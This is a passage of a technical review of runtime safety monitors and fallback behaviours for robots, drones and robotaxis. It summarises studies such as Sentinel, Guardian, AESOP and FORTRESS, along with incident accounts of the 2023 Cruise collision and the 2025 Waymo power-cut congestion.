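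The script did not always help. When the team added strong random disturbances to the arm's movements, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable if the arm carried on, compared with 41 if it used the script. Letting go is also a poor first response if the robot is holding a knife or a full cup of coffee, so the mild response has to suit the object.

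## Delivery robots and robot arms watched by a second model

One of the mildest responses to an alarm is to ask a person to look. Avride, a company with hundreds of delivery robots on city streets, uses a VLM to decide when to ask. The robots steer with onboard sensors and smaller neural networks, which recognise cyclists, wheelchairs and emergency vehicles. But recognising objects is not always enough to understand a scene. A police officer on the pavement may be guarding a crime scene or walking home, and wet cement can look just like ordinary pavement.

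### A cloud model that alerts a remote assistant

*Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026), written by Avride's head of autonomous delivery, describes the company's system. Every few seconds, each robot blurs the faces and number plates in its camera images and sends a snapshot to the cloud, where a large VLM describes the scene and tags any unusual or sensitive situations that its prompt defines. A critical tag alerts a remote assistant, who can open the live video and make sure the robot gives way to emergency workers or stays out of a restricted area.

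The VLM does not steer, because its answers would arrive late and depend on the network connection. The delay also limits its use as a monitor. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a robot covers 7 metres between snapshots taken five seconds apart, and more while the VLM answers and the assistant opens the video. An alert would still come in plenty of time for fire engines blocking the street 50 metres ahead, but perhaps not for the wet cement just around a corner. Nefedov doesn't say how long an alert takes, or what a robot does while it waits for the assistant or when it loses its connection.

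There are no published detection or false-alarm rates either. Avride first used the system to pick out rare scenes to save as training data, and began using it live after finding it "exceptionally accurate". But a missed scene matters much more in live use, where it could mean a robot driving through a crime scene. Engineers can review the saved scenes and count those chosen wrongly, but they may never learn of a scene the VLM overlooked, because it was not saved.

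Even a low error rate could produce many false alarms. If 300 robots each sent a snapshot every five seconds, they would send 216,000 an hour. If the VLM wrongly tagged 1 in 10,000 of them, the assistants would get about 22 false alerts an hour.

### A fast check for erratic movement and a slow one for lack of progress

A robot arm can knock something over long before a cloud model answers. Sentinel, the monitor introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), therefore divides the work between a VLM and a faster detector. It is an early example of this design.

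The robots used diffusion policies, networks that generate a short series of movements by gradually refining random numbers. As with the VLAs that Seligmann and colleagues monitored, successive plans overlap. Two plans can differ even when nothing is wrong, since a robot may reasonably pass an obstacle on either side. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of plans each time and measures how much the distribution of the overlapping movements has changed. It adds up these changes during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set from successful runs.

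This check misses failures in which the robot's plans stay consistent, such as when it stalls or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel gives a VLM the video so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is still making progress. GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to answer, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a lack of progress rarely needs an urgent response.

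In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, the fast check alone caught 44% of them. Together, the two checks caught 93% but raised the false-alarm rate per run by 7 percentage points. The VLM was useful only with video. In one simulated task, GPT-4o misjudged every successful run as a failure when given a single image, but only 9% when given video.

The team also tested Sentinel on a real robot pushing a chair, in ten successful and ten failed runs. The fast check detected eight of the failures, GPT-4o detected nine, and together they detected all ten, with one false alarm. Because there were only ten failures, this result is consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 74%.

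Agia and colleagues use conformal prediction to prove a limit on the chance that the fast check raises a false alarm during a run. They aimed for 5%, but they had only ten calibration runs on the real robot, too few to guarantee a rate below 1 in 11 (about 9%). The proof doesn't cover the VLM's false alarms or limit missed failures.

### Early warnings in robot navigation

Sentinel detects failures as they happen, but a robot moving among people needs a warning before it gets too close. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose VLMs can provide one. They ran three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) on 25 recordings of robots indoors and in outdoor crowds, with 34,912 labelled frames.

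The models classified each frame as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct labels came mainly from measured distances. In the outdoor recordings, for example, a frame was unsafe if a person or obstacle was within 0.5 metres and potentially unsafe if one was within 1.2 metres. The prompt described the three classes in words but did not give these distances. The team tested 96 configurations, with 2 to 32 recent images and with or without data on the robot's motion and lidar distances.

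The most accurate configuration classified 73.4% of frames correctly, but labelling every frame safe would have scored 71.6%. No configuration detected more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames.

The models did better at warning in advance. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events, and the team counted a "potentially unsafe" label before an event as a warning. A warning was actionable if it left enough time to react and brake, with a safety margin, but came no more than five seconds earlier than necessary. The table shows three of the better configurations:

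| Outcome for the 86 events | InternVL, 2 images | InternVL, 6 images | Qwen2.5-VL, 6 images plus motion and lidar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable warning | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| Too early | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| Too late | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| No warning | 7 | 2 | 8 |

With six images, InternVL gave some warning before 98% of the events. Farooq and colleagues take such results as a sign that the models can detect developing danger, but this configuration classified only 54.3% of all frames correctly, which implies that it labeled at least 24% of the safe frames potentially unsafe or unsafe. A model that warns so often will warn before most events whether or not it detects danger. No configuration gave an actionable warning for more than 22% of the events.

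The models ran on recordings, so the study doesn't show how a robot would have responded or whether the answers would have arrived in time. It also tested the models on a task that suits them poorly, judging whether something is within half a metre, which a laser scanner does far more reliably. The results are weak evidence of whether a VLM can recognise a crime scene or wet cement, where a distance sensor doesn't help.

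### Judging whether an arm has completed a step

A VLM has an easier task with robot arms, because it can compare images from before and after a step. For *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM to make this comparison and to check the robot's plan before the robot starts. Since recorded failures are scarce, they used successful runs to create over 36,000 examples, about half of which were failures. In simulation, they altered the movements, for instance by leaving the gripper open. With recordings of real robots, they mostly kept the images and changed the instruction, so that a successful attempt at one task became a failed attempt at another.

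Guardian caught 76% of failed steps and raised false alarms on 9% of successful ones. If its errors were independent, about 38% of faultless five-step tasks would trigger at least one false alarm. It caught 96% of the failures in which nothing had changed, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. It also caught 85% of bad plans and rejected 8% of good ones.

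Each check took 4.3 seconds on a data-centre processor because Guardian writes out its reasoning before answering. A version that answered directly took 0.68 seconds and was slightly less accurate. The written reasoning helped the team find the source of the errors. In a review of 300 examples, between 68% and 93% of the mistakes, depending on the test set, began with a wrong description of the images. Most of the monitor's mistakes were therefore in perception, which is what a monitor for a VLM-based robot is supposed to check.

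Pacaud and colleagues then let the verifier intervene on a real arm. After an alarm, the robot planned again or repeated the step, up to three times. In half of the runs, a person moved or swapped objects while the arm was working. The table adds up the results for three tasks:

| Verifier | Successes in 60 normal runs | Successes in 60 disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| The same VLM without failure training | 28 | 25 |
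| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The untrained VLM helped when a person interfered but may have made normal runs worse, because there it had more chances to interrupt work that was going well. The drop from 34 to 28 could be due to chance, but Pacaud and colleagues attribute it to the model's difficulty in telling success from failure.

Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, focused on robots that do something sensible but different from what they were told, such as lifting the red block instead of the blue one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM and added three small classifiers that read its inner layers and vote together with its written answer. Their published recall is the share of successes that the model recognised, not the share of failures it caught. The figures that matter for a monitor can be worked out from the published precision and recall:

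| Model and test data | Accuracy | Mismatches caught | False alarms on correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FailSense, simulation | 91% | 87% | 6% |
| I-FailSense, real robots | 74% | 79% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B without extra training, real robots | 75% | 91% | 40% |

On real robots, the specialised model was no more accurate than a larger general one. It also transferred poorly in Pacaud and colleagues' comparison, judging completed steps with 43% to 53% accuracy on three unfamiliar sets of real images. On the same sets, Guardian scored 77% to 86%, and GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 with no training on robot failures, scored 77% to 80%.

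### A VLM judge against an internal probe

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a VLM judge with a probe that reads a VLA's internal activity. Like SAFE, the probe learns from one label per run, but it does not treat every step of a failed run as a failure. Training pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in successful ones. It also finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it, so the probe can learn roughly when failures begin without anyone labeling the time.

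The judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, which used the images so far to give a verdict at each step. The team tested both on simulated LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, on which guessing would score 50%.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| VLM judge | 71.2% | 2.343 seconds |
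| Internal probe | 84.3% | 0.001 seconds |

The difference in speed decides the choice for anything urgent, but the difference in accuracy depends partly on how the team used the judge. A single "failure" verdict counted the whole run as failed, so even rare mistakes could add up over a long run. Requiring several failure verdicts in a row might have narrowed the gap. The team also calibrated the probe's threshold on successful runs, with false-alarm targets of 15% to 25% per run, which most operators would find too high.

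The probe needs access to the VLA's internal activity and examples of its failures. An operator can use the judge with a robot whose software is closed, because the judge needs only images and a task description.

### Checking the order of events

A monitor can also compare images without putting a question into words. Many vision networks turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) uses distances between embeddings to check what happens and in what order.

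An engineer might supply one reference image of the gripper holding a cup and another of the cup on a shelf. Each image defines a test that passes while the current camera view is close enough to that image. The logic combines these tests with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A rule could require the gripper to hold the cup before the cup reaches the shelf, and never to enter a forbidden area. An arm that performs the right steps in the wrong order would violate the rule even if every camera image looked normal.

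On recordings of real robots, the method had an average F1 score of 0.813 for recognising such events, compared with 0.390 for the VLM Qwen2-VL-2B. The method got the order of events right in four of five episodes, but five episodes are too few to estimate a rate.

This comparison does not show that embeddings beat current VLMs. Qwen2-VL-2B dates from 2024 and has 2 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Guardian or the judge in Park and colleagues' test. The embedding method also had the advantage of reference images and calibrated thresholds. A fairer test would give the same reference images to a leading 2026 model. None of the studies in this section used such a model as a live judge, so their detection rates may understate what is now possible. Delays may also differ, and larger models are not necessarily faster.

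### Separate safety modules or a safer policy

Kim, Chen and colleagues argue in their ICML 2026 position paper that robots using foundation models need modular guardrails, safety components separate from the policy that chooses the robot's actions. They think training and advance testing are not enough because a robot working outside controlled settings will encounter tasks, places and expectations that nobody foresaw.

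Separating the monitor from the policy has practical advantages. A company can test the monitor alone and replace it without retraining the policy. Nefedov says Avride's cloud layer can use any provider's model, and the company can make it check for a new kind of hazard by editing the prompt. A separate monitor can also use sensors that the policy doesn't, which may reveal mistakes that the policy's view of the scene cannot.

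The argument for building safety into the policy is that a monitor acts only after the policy has chosen a bad action, and often has no better one to offer. A policy trained to slow down near people may never reach a state where a monitor has to stop it. In Bhatt and colleagues' driving tests, retraining the model helped more than applying a threshold to its plans. A monitor's interventions can also do harm, and the untrained verifier's may have done so in Pacaud and colleagues' normal runs.

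With safety training alone, the main evidence that a policy will behave well elsewhere is that it behaved well in training. If distribution shift undermines that behaviour, nothing else can catch the error. The two approaches therefore work best together, with training making dangerous situations rare and a separate monitor handling those that remain.

An internal probe is a separate component that can stop the robot, but it relies on the policy's own representation of the scene. If the camera or the policy's vision network misses a hand, the probe may miss it too. An engineer would also have to retrain or recalibrate the probe whenever the policy changes, which removes part of the benefit of a separate module.

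### Who checks the watcher

At Avride, a person steps in only when the VLM raises an alert, so there may be nobody watching when the VLM misses a hazard. A second VLM could review the same snapshots, but different models often make the same mistakes, and a dirty lens would affect every model that sees only the snapshots.

None of these systems has a bound on missed hazards. Sentinel's fast check and Park and colleagues' probe have conformal limits on false alarms only. Guardian and I-FailSense have detection rates measured on test sets, which are not guaranteed for a new robot or building. Calibration raised the recall of the embedding tests from 0.83 to 0.93, but no threshold can help with a hazard that has no reference image. Podolinsky and colleagues came closer by certifying a minimum rate of early detection for their robot-arm probe, but this guarantee often failed to hold on new tasks.

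An operator could put an upper limit on the share of hazards the watcher misses by collecting hazards independently of it. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is below 1% would take about 300 independent hazardous scenes, and the watcher would have to catch every one in time. If 1 in 100,000 snapshots showed a hazard, people would have to review about 30 million random snapshots to find that many. Incident reports, staged scenes and hazards that the onboard sensors detect would supply examples faster, although staged scenes may be easier to recognise than real ones.

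The result would apply only to the model, prompt and camera that the operator tested, and Avride continually tries new models to find the most accurate one to use.

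## Drones: keeping a safe fallback while a slow model decides

A delivery robot can often stand still while a remote assistant looks through its camera, but a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 20 metres while a model reasons for two seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 12.5 metres to stop, so it would hit a wall that was 30 metres away when the model started.

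A two-second wait is realistic for a short query. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) measured a median of 2.11 seconds for one fresh query to Claude Sonnet 4.6 over the internet. Models that interpret images can take longer. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026), the VLM that guided a simulated drone best took 5.67 seconds on average and up to 8.36. By the time the model called for a turn, the drone had flown past the right place, so the software sent it back to where it had taken the picture. Flying back can correct a late turn, but it doesn't help if a warning about an obstacle arrives too late.

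### A fast detector and a slower judge

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues at Stanford University and NVIDIA described an early approach to the problem, called AESOP, in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). AESOP splits the monitor into a fast detector of unusual scenes and a slower language model that judges whether they matter.

The fast detector works on text descriptions of the scene. An object detector lists the objects in the camera's view and where they are, such as "on the red box" or "on the ground". A small language model turns the list into an embedding, and the software compares it with stored embeddings from earlier, uneventful flights. If the embedding differs too much from its closest match, the fast detector raises an alarm. In most of the tests, the team set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the difference scores from normal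 scenes, so about 5% of normal observations would trigger an alarm. That is a high rate per check, but a false alarm only starts the slower model and makes the drone more cautious for a few seconds.

The slower model reads the same description and chooses between continuing and one of several listed fallbacks. Sinha and colleagues tested this step on written scenes that an air taxi might encounter. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. When it answered immediately, the figures were 65% and 6%. But the step-by-step answers took an average of 18.9 seconds to reach the drone's computer from the cloud.

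### Keeping the fallbacks within reach

AESOP's controller makes sure that the fallbacks on offer are still possible when the answer arrives. Several times a second, it plans one normal route, numbered 0, and one route for each fallback *i*. It looks for the normal route with the lowest cost *C*, such as the distance left to the goal, that meets these conditions:

- *x*ᵢ(*k* + 1) = *f*(*x*ᵢ(*k*), *u*ᵢ(*k*)). Every route starts from the drone's current state and follows the model of motion *f*, where *x* is the state (position, speed and so on) and *u* is the command. All states and commands stay within set limits.
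- *x*ᵢ(*T* + 1) is in *R*ᵢ. The route for fallback *i* ends in its safe region *R*ᵢ, such as a landing site, within the planning horizon of *T* steps.
- *u*ᵢ(0) = *u*₀(0). Every fallback route begins with the same command as the normal route.
- *u*ᵢ(*k*) = *u*ⱼ(*k*) for *k* = 0 to *K*. All the fallback routes use the same commands for *K* steps, the longest time the language model may take.

The third condition lets the drone take its next normal step without losing a fallback. The fourth lets it begin a fallback before knowing which one it will need. If one landing site is to the left and another to the right, the drone will usually slow down along the shared part of the two routes before they separate. After an alarm, the controller keeps the list of fallbacks fixed and counts down both *K* and *T*.

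Sinha and colleagues prove that if these conditions can be met at the start, the drone always stays within its limits and always has at least one fallback. If the language model chooses a fallback, the drone reaches that fallback's safe region within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof reuses the previous plan. After the drone carries out the first command of a fallback route, the remaining commands still lead to the safe region, and the controller can add one that keeps the drone there.

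This requires an accurate model of motion, safe regions where the drone can stay indefinitely, and an answer within *K* steps. During normal flight, the proof guarantees only one fallback. Two routes that share their next ten commands share only nine after the drone carries out the first, so the controller may have to drop a fallback from the list. After the alarm fixes the list, every fallback on it stays reachable until the answer is due.

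In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly, AESOP always reached the region that the language model chose. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that planned a fallback only after the model answered succeeded in 15%. In one failure, the planner that ignored the delay had two grassy fields within reach when the alarm came. It flew on, and by the time the model chose a field, only a rooftop and a parking lot were reachable. The 100% result confirms that the controller works as designed in a simulation that met the proof's conditions. The simulation did not test perception, because it supplied the scene descriptions as text.

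### The hardware test and late answers

The team also flew a real drone that was supposed to land on a red box. Its fallbacks were to land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. The object detector and the embedding model together took 53 milliseconds per image, which allows 18.8 checks a second. At 10 metres a second, a drone would cover about half a metre between checks.

When another drone stood on the red box, the system chose the blue one. When both boxes were occupied, it chose the holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor set off the fast detector, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned. These demonstrations covered a few scenarios and did not measure a failure rate. The drone flew at less than 1 metre a second, and a motion-capture system in the room tracked its position.

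To choose *K*, Sinha and colleagues sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5, which they used because it was faster than GPT-4. They set the limit at 4.3 seconds, which 95% of the answers met. No answer was late during the flights, but about one in 20 could be, and the proof does not cover late answers. They leave open what the drone should do when time runs out.

*Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a method that needs no limit on reasoning time. A simulated ground robot calculates the last moment it can start braking and still avoid walls and pedestrians, with conformal margins for errors in its predictions. It brakes at that moment whether or not the model has answered, and takes a new route only if the route passes the same check. In live runs on a computer suitable for a robot, the model's reasoning took 26 to 93 seconds on average, depending on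 the task and the computer's other work. Full reasoning reduced the share of runs in which the robot entered a closed corridor from 25% to 1%.

In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit anything while it was moving. But the safety check doesn't cover what happens after the robot stops, and pedestrians who never gave way walked into the stopped robot in 23% of the main missions. Stopping can do more harm on a road, where other vehicles are moving fast. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) therefore treats stopping as the first of four fallbacks, followed by backing up, planning again and calling a person. It also recommends reporting how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful.

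### Preparing before the alarm

AESOP needs an engineer to list the safe regions in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, which finds safe regions during normal flight, when there is time to query slow models.

First, a VLM receives a camera image and an instruction such as "point to empty, horizontal building roofs". It marks points in the image, and a depth camera converts them into positions. This takes 5.8 seconds, and the drone stores these positions.

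Second, a language model lists about ten general dangers for the setting, such as "near human" or "high temperature", in 4 to 16 seconds. The software then compares embeddings of these dangers with embeddings of known safe scenes to set a similarity threshold for each danger. It treats a place as unsafe if the objects nearby resemble a danger more closely than nearly all the safe scenes do. On a four-legged robot at a construction site, the software judged a person and a ladder safe separately, but it matched a person standing on a ladder to "worker injury".

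When a separate monitor raises an alarm, the drone only has to plan a path to one of the stored goals. The planner looks for the path whose worst point is least dangerous:

minimise, over all paths, the largest value of *θ*ₕ(*x*) over all dangers *h* and all points *x* on the path,

where *θ*ₕ(*x*) is above zero if point *x* is unsafe because of danger *h*. Collision counts as one of the dangers. A path is acceptable if the largest value is zero or less. If no such path exists, the planner tries another goal. On the drone, the danger check took 0.011 seconds and the planner 1.28 seconds on average, during which a drone at 10 metres a second would still cover 13 metres.

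Ganai and colleagues compared the danger check with simply asking a reasoning model whether each scene was safe. The table shows the results for the robot at the construction site:

| Method | Unsafe scenes caught | Safe scenes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with the Qwen2 embedding model | 82% | 98% |
| FORTRESS with the Voyage AI embedding model | 59% | 87% |
| FORTRESS with the OpenAI embedding model | 51% | 82% |
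| Asking o3-mini | 95% | 80% |
| Asking o4-mini | 100% | 70% |

FORTRESS had the highest average of the two rates, 90% compared with 87% for o3-mini, but only with one of the embedding models. With another, it missed about half of the unsafe scenes. The reasoning models caught more dangers but also rejected more safe places. Their main disadvantage was that they took about three seconds per answer, and a planner has to check many points.

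In a driving simulator adapted for drones, the team also tested complete plans for landing on a roof. FORTRESS succeeded more than 90% of the time. A planner based on AESOP sometimes flew close to fire engines or people at a rooftop party. A third method, Safe-Lang, kept 4 metres away from every detected object and often found no path at all. All three methods had the same goals and path planner, so the comparison shows the benefit of distinguishing dangerous objects from harmless ones. AESOP was built to keep fallbacks reachable during a delay, which the comparison does not test. FORTRESS does not require fallbacks to stay reachable. Ganai and colleagues prove that the drone can safely follow an acceptable path if the planner finds one, but there may be no such path by the time of the alarm.

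On real hardware, the drone could choose among model rooftops, including one on fire, one with a ladder and caution tape, and one with parked vehicles. It landed on a roof garden. This was also a demonstration with motion capture, so it gives no success rate.

### Stopping a robot arm partway through a task

AESOP and FORTRESS leave the fallback to a conventional controller, whereas a VLA controls the movements itself. Developers can try to train a VLA not to carry out certain tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether this training still works once a task is under way in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026). In simulation, the original OpenVLA-OFT began a prohibited task, and a retrained version took over early in the task or about midway through.

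One version had learned to refuse by returning the arm to its starting position. It never turned on the stove when it controlled the arm from the start, but it did so in 97.5% of runs after an early takeover and in all runs after a midway takeover. Its training examples for the stove had ended before the arm touched the knob, so it had not learned to refuse from later positions. In another task, it did not place the bottle, but it dropped it or let it fall in 65% of midway takeovers.

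Liu and colleagues instead taught the VLA to hold still. They took recordings of the prohibited task and replaced each correct action with "do not move the arm, and leave the gripper as it is". They trained the model on these altered recordings, and also on unchanged recordings of permitted tasks so that it would keep its other skills.

| Result | Original VLA | Trained to return | Trained to hold |
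|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited task completed after takeover | 99.7% | 11.6% | 1.3% |
| Object dropped or other physical incident | 12.1% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Average movement of the held object | 28.7 cm | 27.6 cm | 3.1 cm |

The model trained to hold still completed 93% to 97% of the permitted tasks, close to the original model's 94% to 99%. The training had to cover the whole task. When Liu and colleagues trained the VLA to hold still only in the moments before the gripper closed, it completed nearly every prohibited task after a takeover.

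Holding was less reliable in one task, moving a bowl from between a plate and a small dish, which the model still finished in 27.5% of runs after a midway takeover. The study includes only tasks in which holding still is safe, which the team checked by sending the arm a fixed command to stay where it was. Under that command, objects moved about 1.3 centimetres on average, less than they did under the trained model. The fixed command is therefore the better choice for these tasks if a monitor can override the VLA. The training is more useful where nothing outside the model can intervene, but then the fallback depends on the same network as the behaviour it has to stop.

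### Is the landing site really clear?

A drone holds still by hovering, which drains the battery, so it eventually has to land. AESOP's proof shows that the drone can reach a landing site, but not that the site is clear. In the hardware test with both boxes occupied, the blue box was listed as a fallback even though another drone was standing on it, and only the language model's judgement kept the drone from landing there.

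That judgement depends on the object detector, which supplies the descriptions to both the fast detector and the language model. If the object detector misses the drone on the blue box, neither stage can correct the error, which makes it a common-cause fault. In a test on simulated driving scenes, the best fast detector was 94% accurate with perfect object descriptions and 70% accurate with the object detector's descriptions. Sinha and colleagues attribute the drop to the images looking artificial, and expect real images to cause fewer errors.

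Errors in the two stages also add up. Suppose the fast detector catches 95% of dangerous anomalies and the language model judges 89% of those correctly. The drone would then fail to start a fallback in about 15% of dangerous anomalies, even though every condition of the proof was met.

FORTRESS has a similar weakness. Its VLM sometimes suggests landing points near people or cars, and the system relies on an object detector to reject them. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that FORTRESS treats a fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure state. A danger would go unnoticed if the detector missed it or if it resembled no known failure state.

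A stored landing site can also become unsafe before the drone arrives. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a VLM to check the site from a distance and again close up. Conventional software first finds flat surfaces, and the VLM ranks up to five of them. The second check can catch a person who has just walked onto the site, but it uses the same camera and model as the first. The method also assumes that the camera and lidar stay reliable throughout the landing, which may be false if a camera fault caused the alarm.

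Other sensors and records can check parts of the fallback without the distrusted model:

| Source | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation with integrity monitoring | whether the drone is over the chosen site | anything on the site |
| Lidar or radar | height, flatness and large obstacles | water, thin wires, or a weak roof |
| Thermal camera | fire, and often people | people on a surface as warm as they are |
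| Surveyed map | buildings, power lines and permitted landing sites | anything that has changed since the survey |
| Record of the drone's own path | a route that was clear moments ago | anything that has since moved into it |

The accuracy of satellite navigation also determines how large a landing site must be. If the horizontal protection level is 15 metres, a drone that relies on satellite navigation alone can't be sure of landing on a roof 10 metres wide. An engineer could account for this in AESOP by shrinking each safe region by the protection level on every side, which would remove some small sites from the list. The indoor tests avoided this problem by using motion capture, which is far more accurate than satellite navigation.

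Maps can supply some of the context that lidar lacks. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) combines overhead images with records of what each place is used for. A map can identify a flat, open area as a school playground, but it doesn't show whether children are there now. *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning for Interpretable Safe UAV Landing* (2025) keeps the landing rules separate from the perception model so that engineers can check the rules in advance, though a rule against landing near people still depends on detecting them.

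A robot that goes back the way it came doesn't have to judge a new site. In *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025), a ground robot replays its recent commands in reverse or turns away from whatever looked unfamiliar, and calls for help if repeated attempts fail. *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) applies a similar idea to drones whose cameras go dark for several seconds. The drones brake and briefly retrace their path, which adds about 9 to 14 seconds to a flight. Real drones would still need to detect obstacles while retracing their path, because a person or another drone may have moved into it.

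The fallback that depends least on the distrusted model is to land on a surveyed pad that people keep clear. The drone finds the pad by satellite navigation and uses lidar to check for obstacles before touchdown. A delivery company could build such pads, but its drones would always have to stay within reach of one.

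## Robotaxis: when stopping or pulling over is not safe

Unlike a drone, which can keep a surveyed landing pad within reach, a robotaxi has to stop on streets that other people are using. When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, it should reach a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an industry standard.

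Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the definition of a minimal risk condition only requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that makes the risk as low as possible. The right way to stop also depends on the road and the fault. The definition *Minimal risk condition* from BSI, Britain's national standards body, gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault that pulls onto the hard shoulder of a highway, and a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar that stops at once.

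### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) later released a reconstruction by the engineering firm Exponent, with large parts blacked out. The table combines Exponent's timings with details from Koopman:

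| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The car detects the pedestrian and starts tracking her correctly |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, at the last moment when braking could have avoided contact |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car starts braking and steering to avoid an unidentified obstacle |
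| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

The software inferred where the car had been hit from the objects it was tracking just before the impact. By then the lidar could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping place. Correcting either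 error would probably have kept the car still.

The car had therefore detected the collision but had not located the person, and the fallback then added to her injuries. The software's collision response treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so a better label would not have helped. The readable parts of Exponent's report describe a learned model for predicting movement but mention no VLM. A VLM might have recognised the pedestrian's legs, which were visible in a side camera throughout, but the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second, far less time than a VLM needs to produce an output.

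Pulling over also relied on the tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. The dragging ended when a simpler check detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others and put the car into a degraded state in which it had to stop. That check could not identify a person, but it did not depend on the cameras or lidar. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

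The remote assistants connected quickly but too late, because the car did not wait for them. Koopman recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the system knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane so quickly.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. The company stated that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing record from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed the case in January 2025.

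### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waiting for a person to respond can also do harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

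By Waymo's account, the cars detected the dark traffic lights and generally had the right rule for them. The harm came from their fallback, which was to wait in the road. The account does not mention a VLM.

An example with invented figures shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars normally sends 20 requests a minute to 20 assistants, who take 30 seconds to answer each one. On average ten assistants are busy, and hardly any car has to wait. Now suppose a power cut triples the rate at which moving cars send requests. If every car kept moving, the fleet would send 60 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 40. The queue grows until so many cars have stopped that the others send only 40 a minute. At that point about 270 cars, a third of the fleet, are waiting, each for nearly seven minutes.

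In general, if demand with every car moving is *d* and the assistants' capacity is *c*, the share of the fleet standing still settles at

1 − *c*/*d*, whenever *d* is greater than *c*.

An operator that staffs for ordinary days assumes that cars will need help at different times. A power cut is a common-cause fault that affects the whole fleet at once, so the average number of requests is a poor guide to how many assistants the fleet needs.

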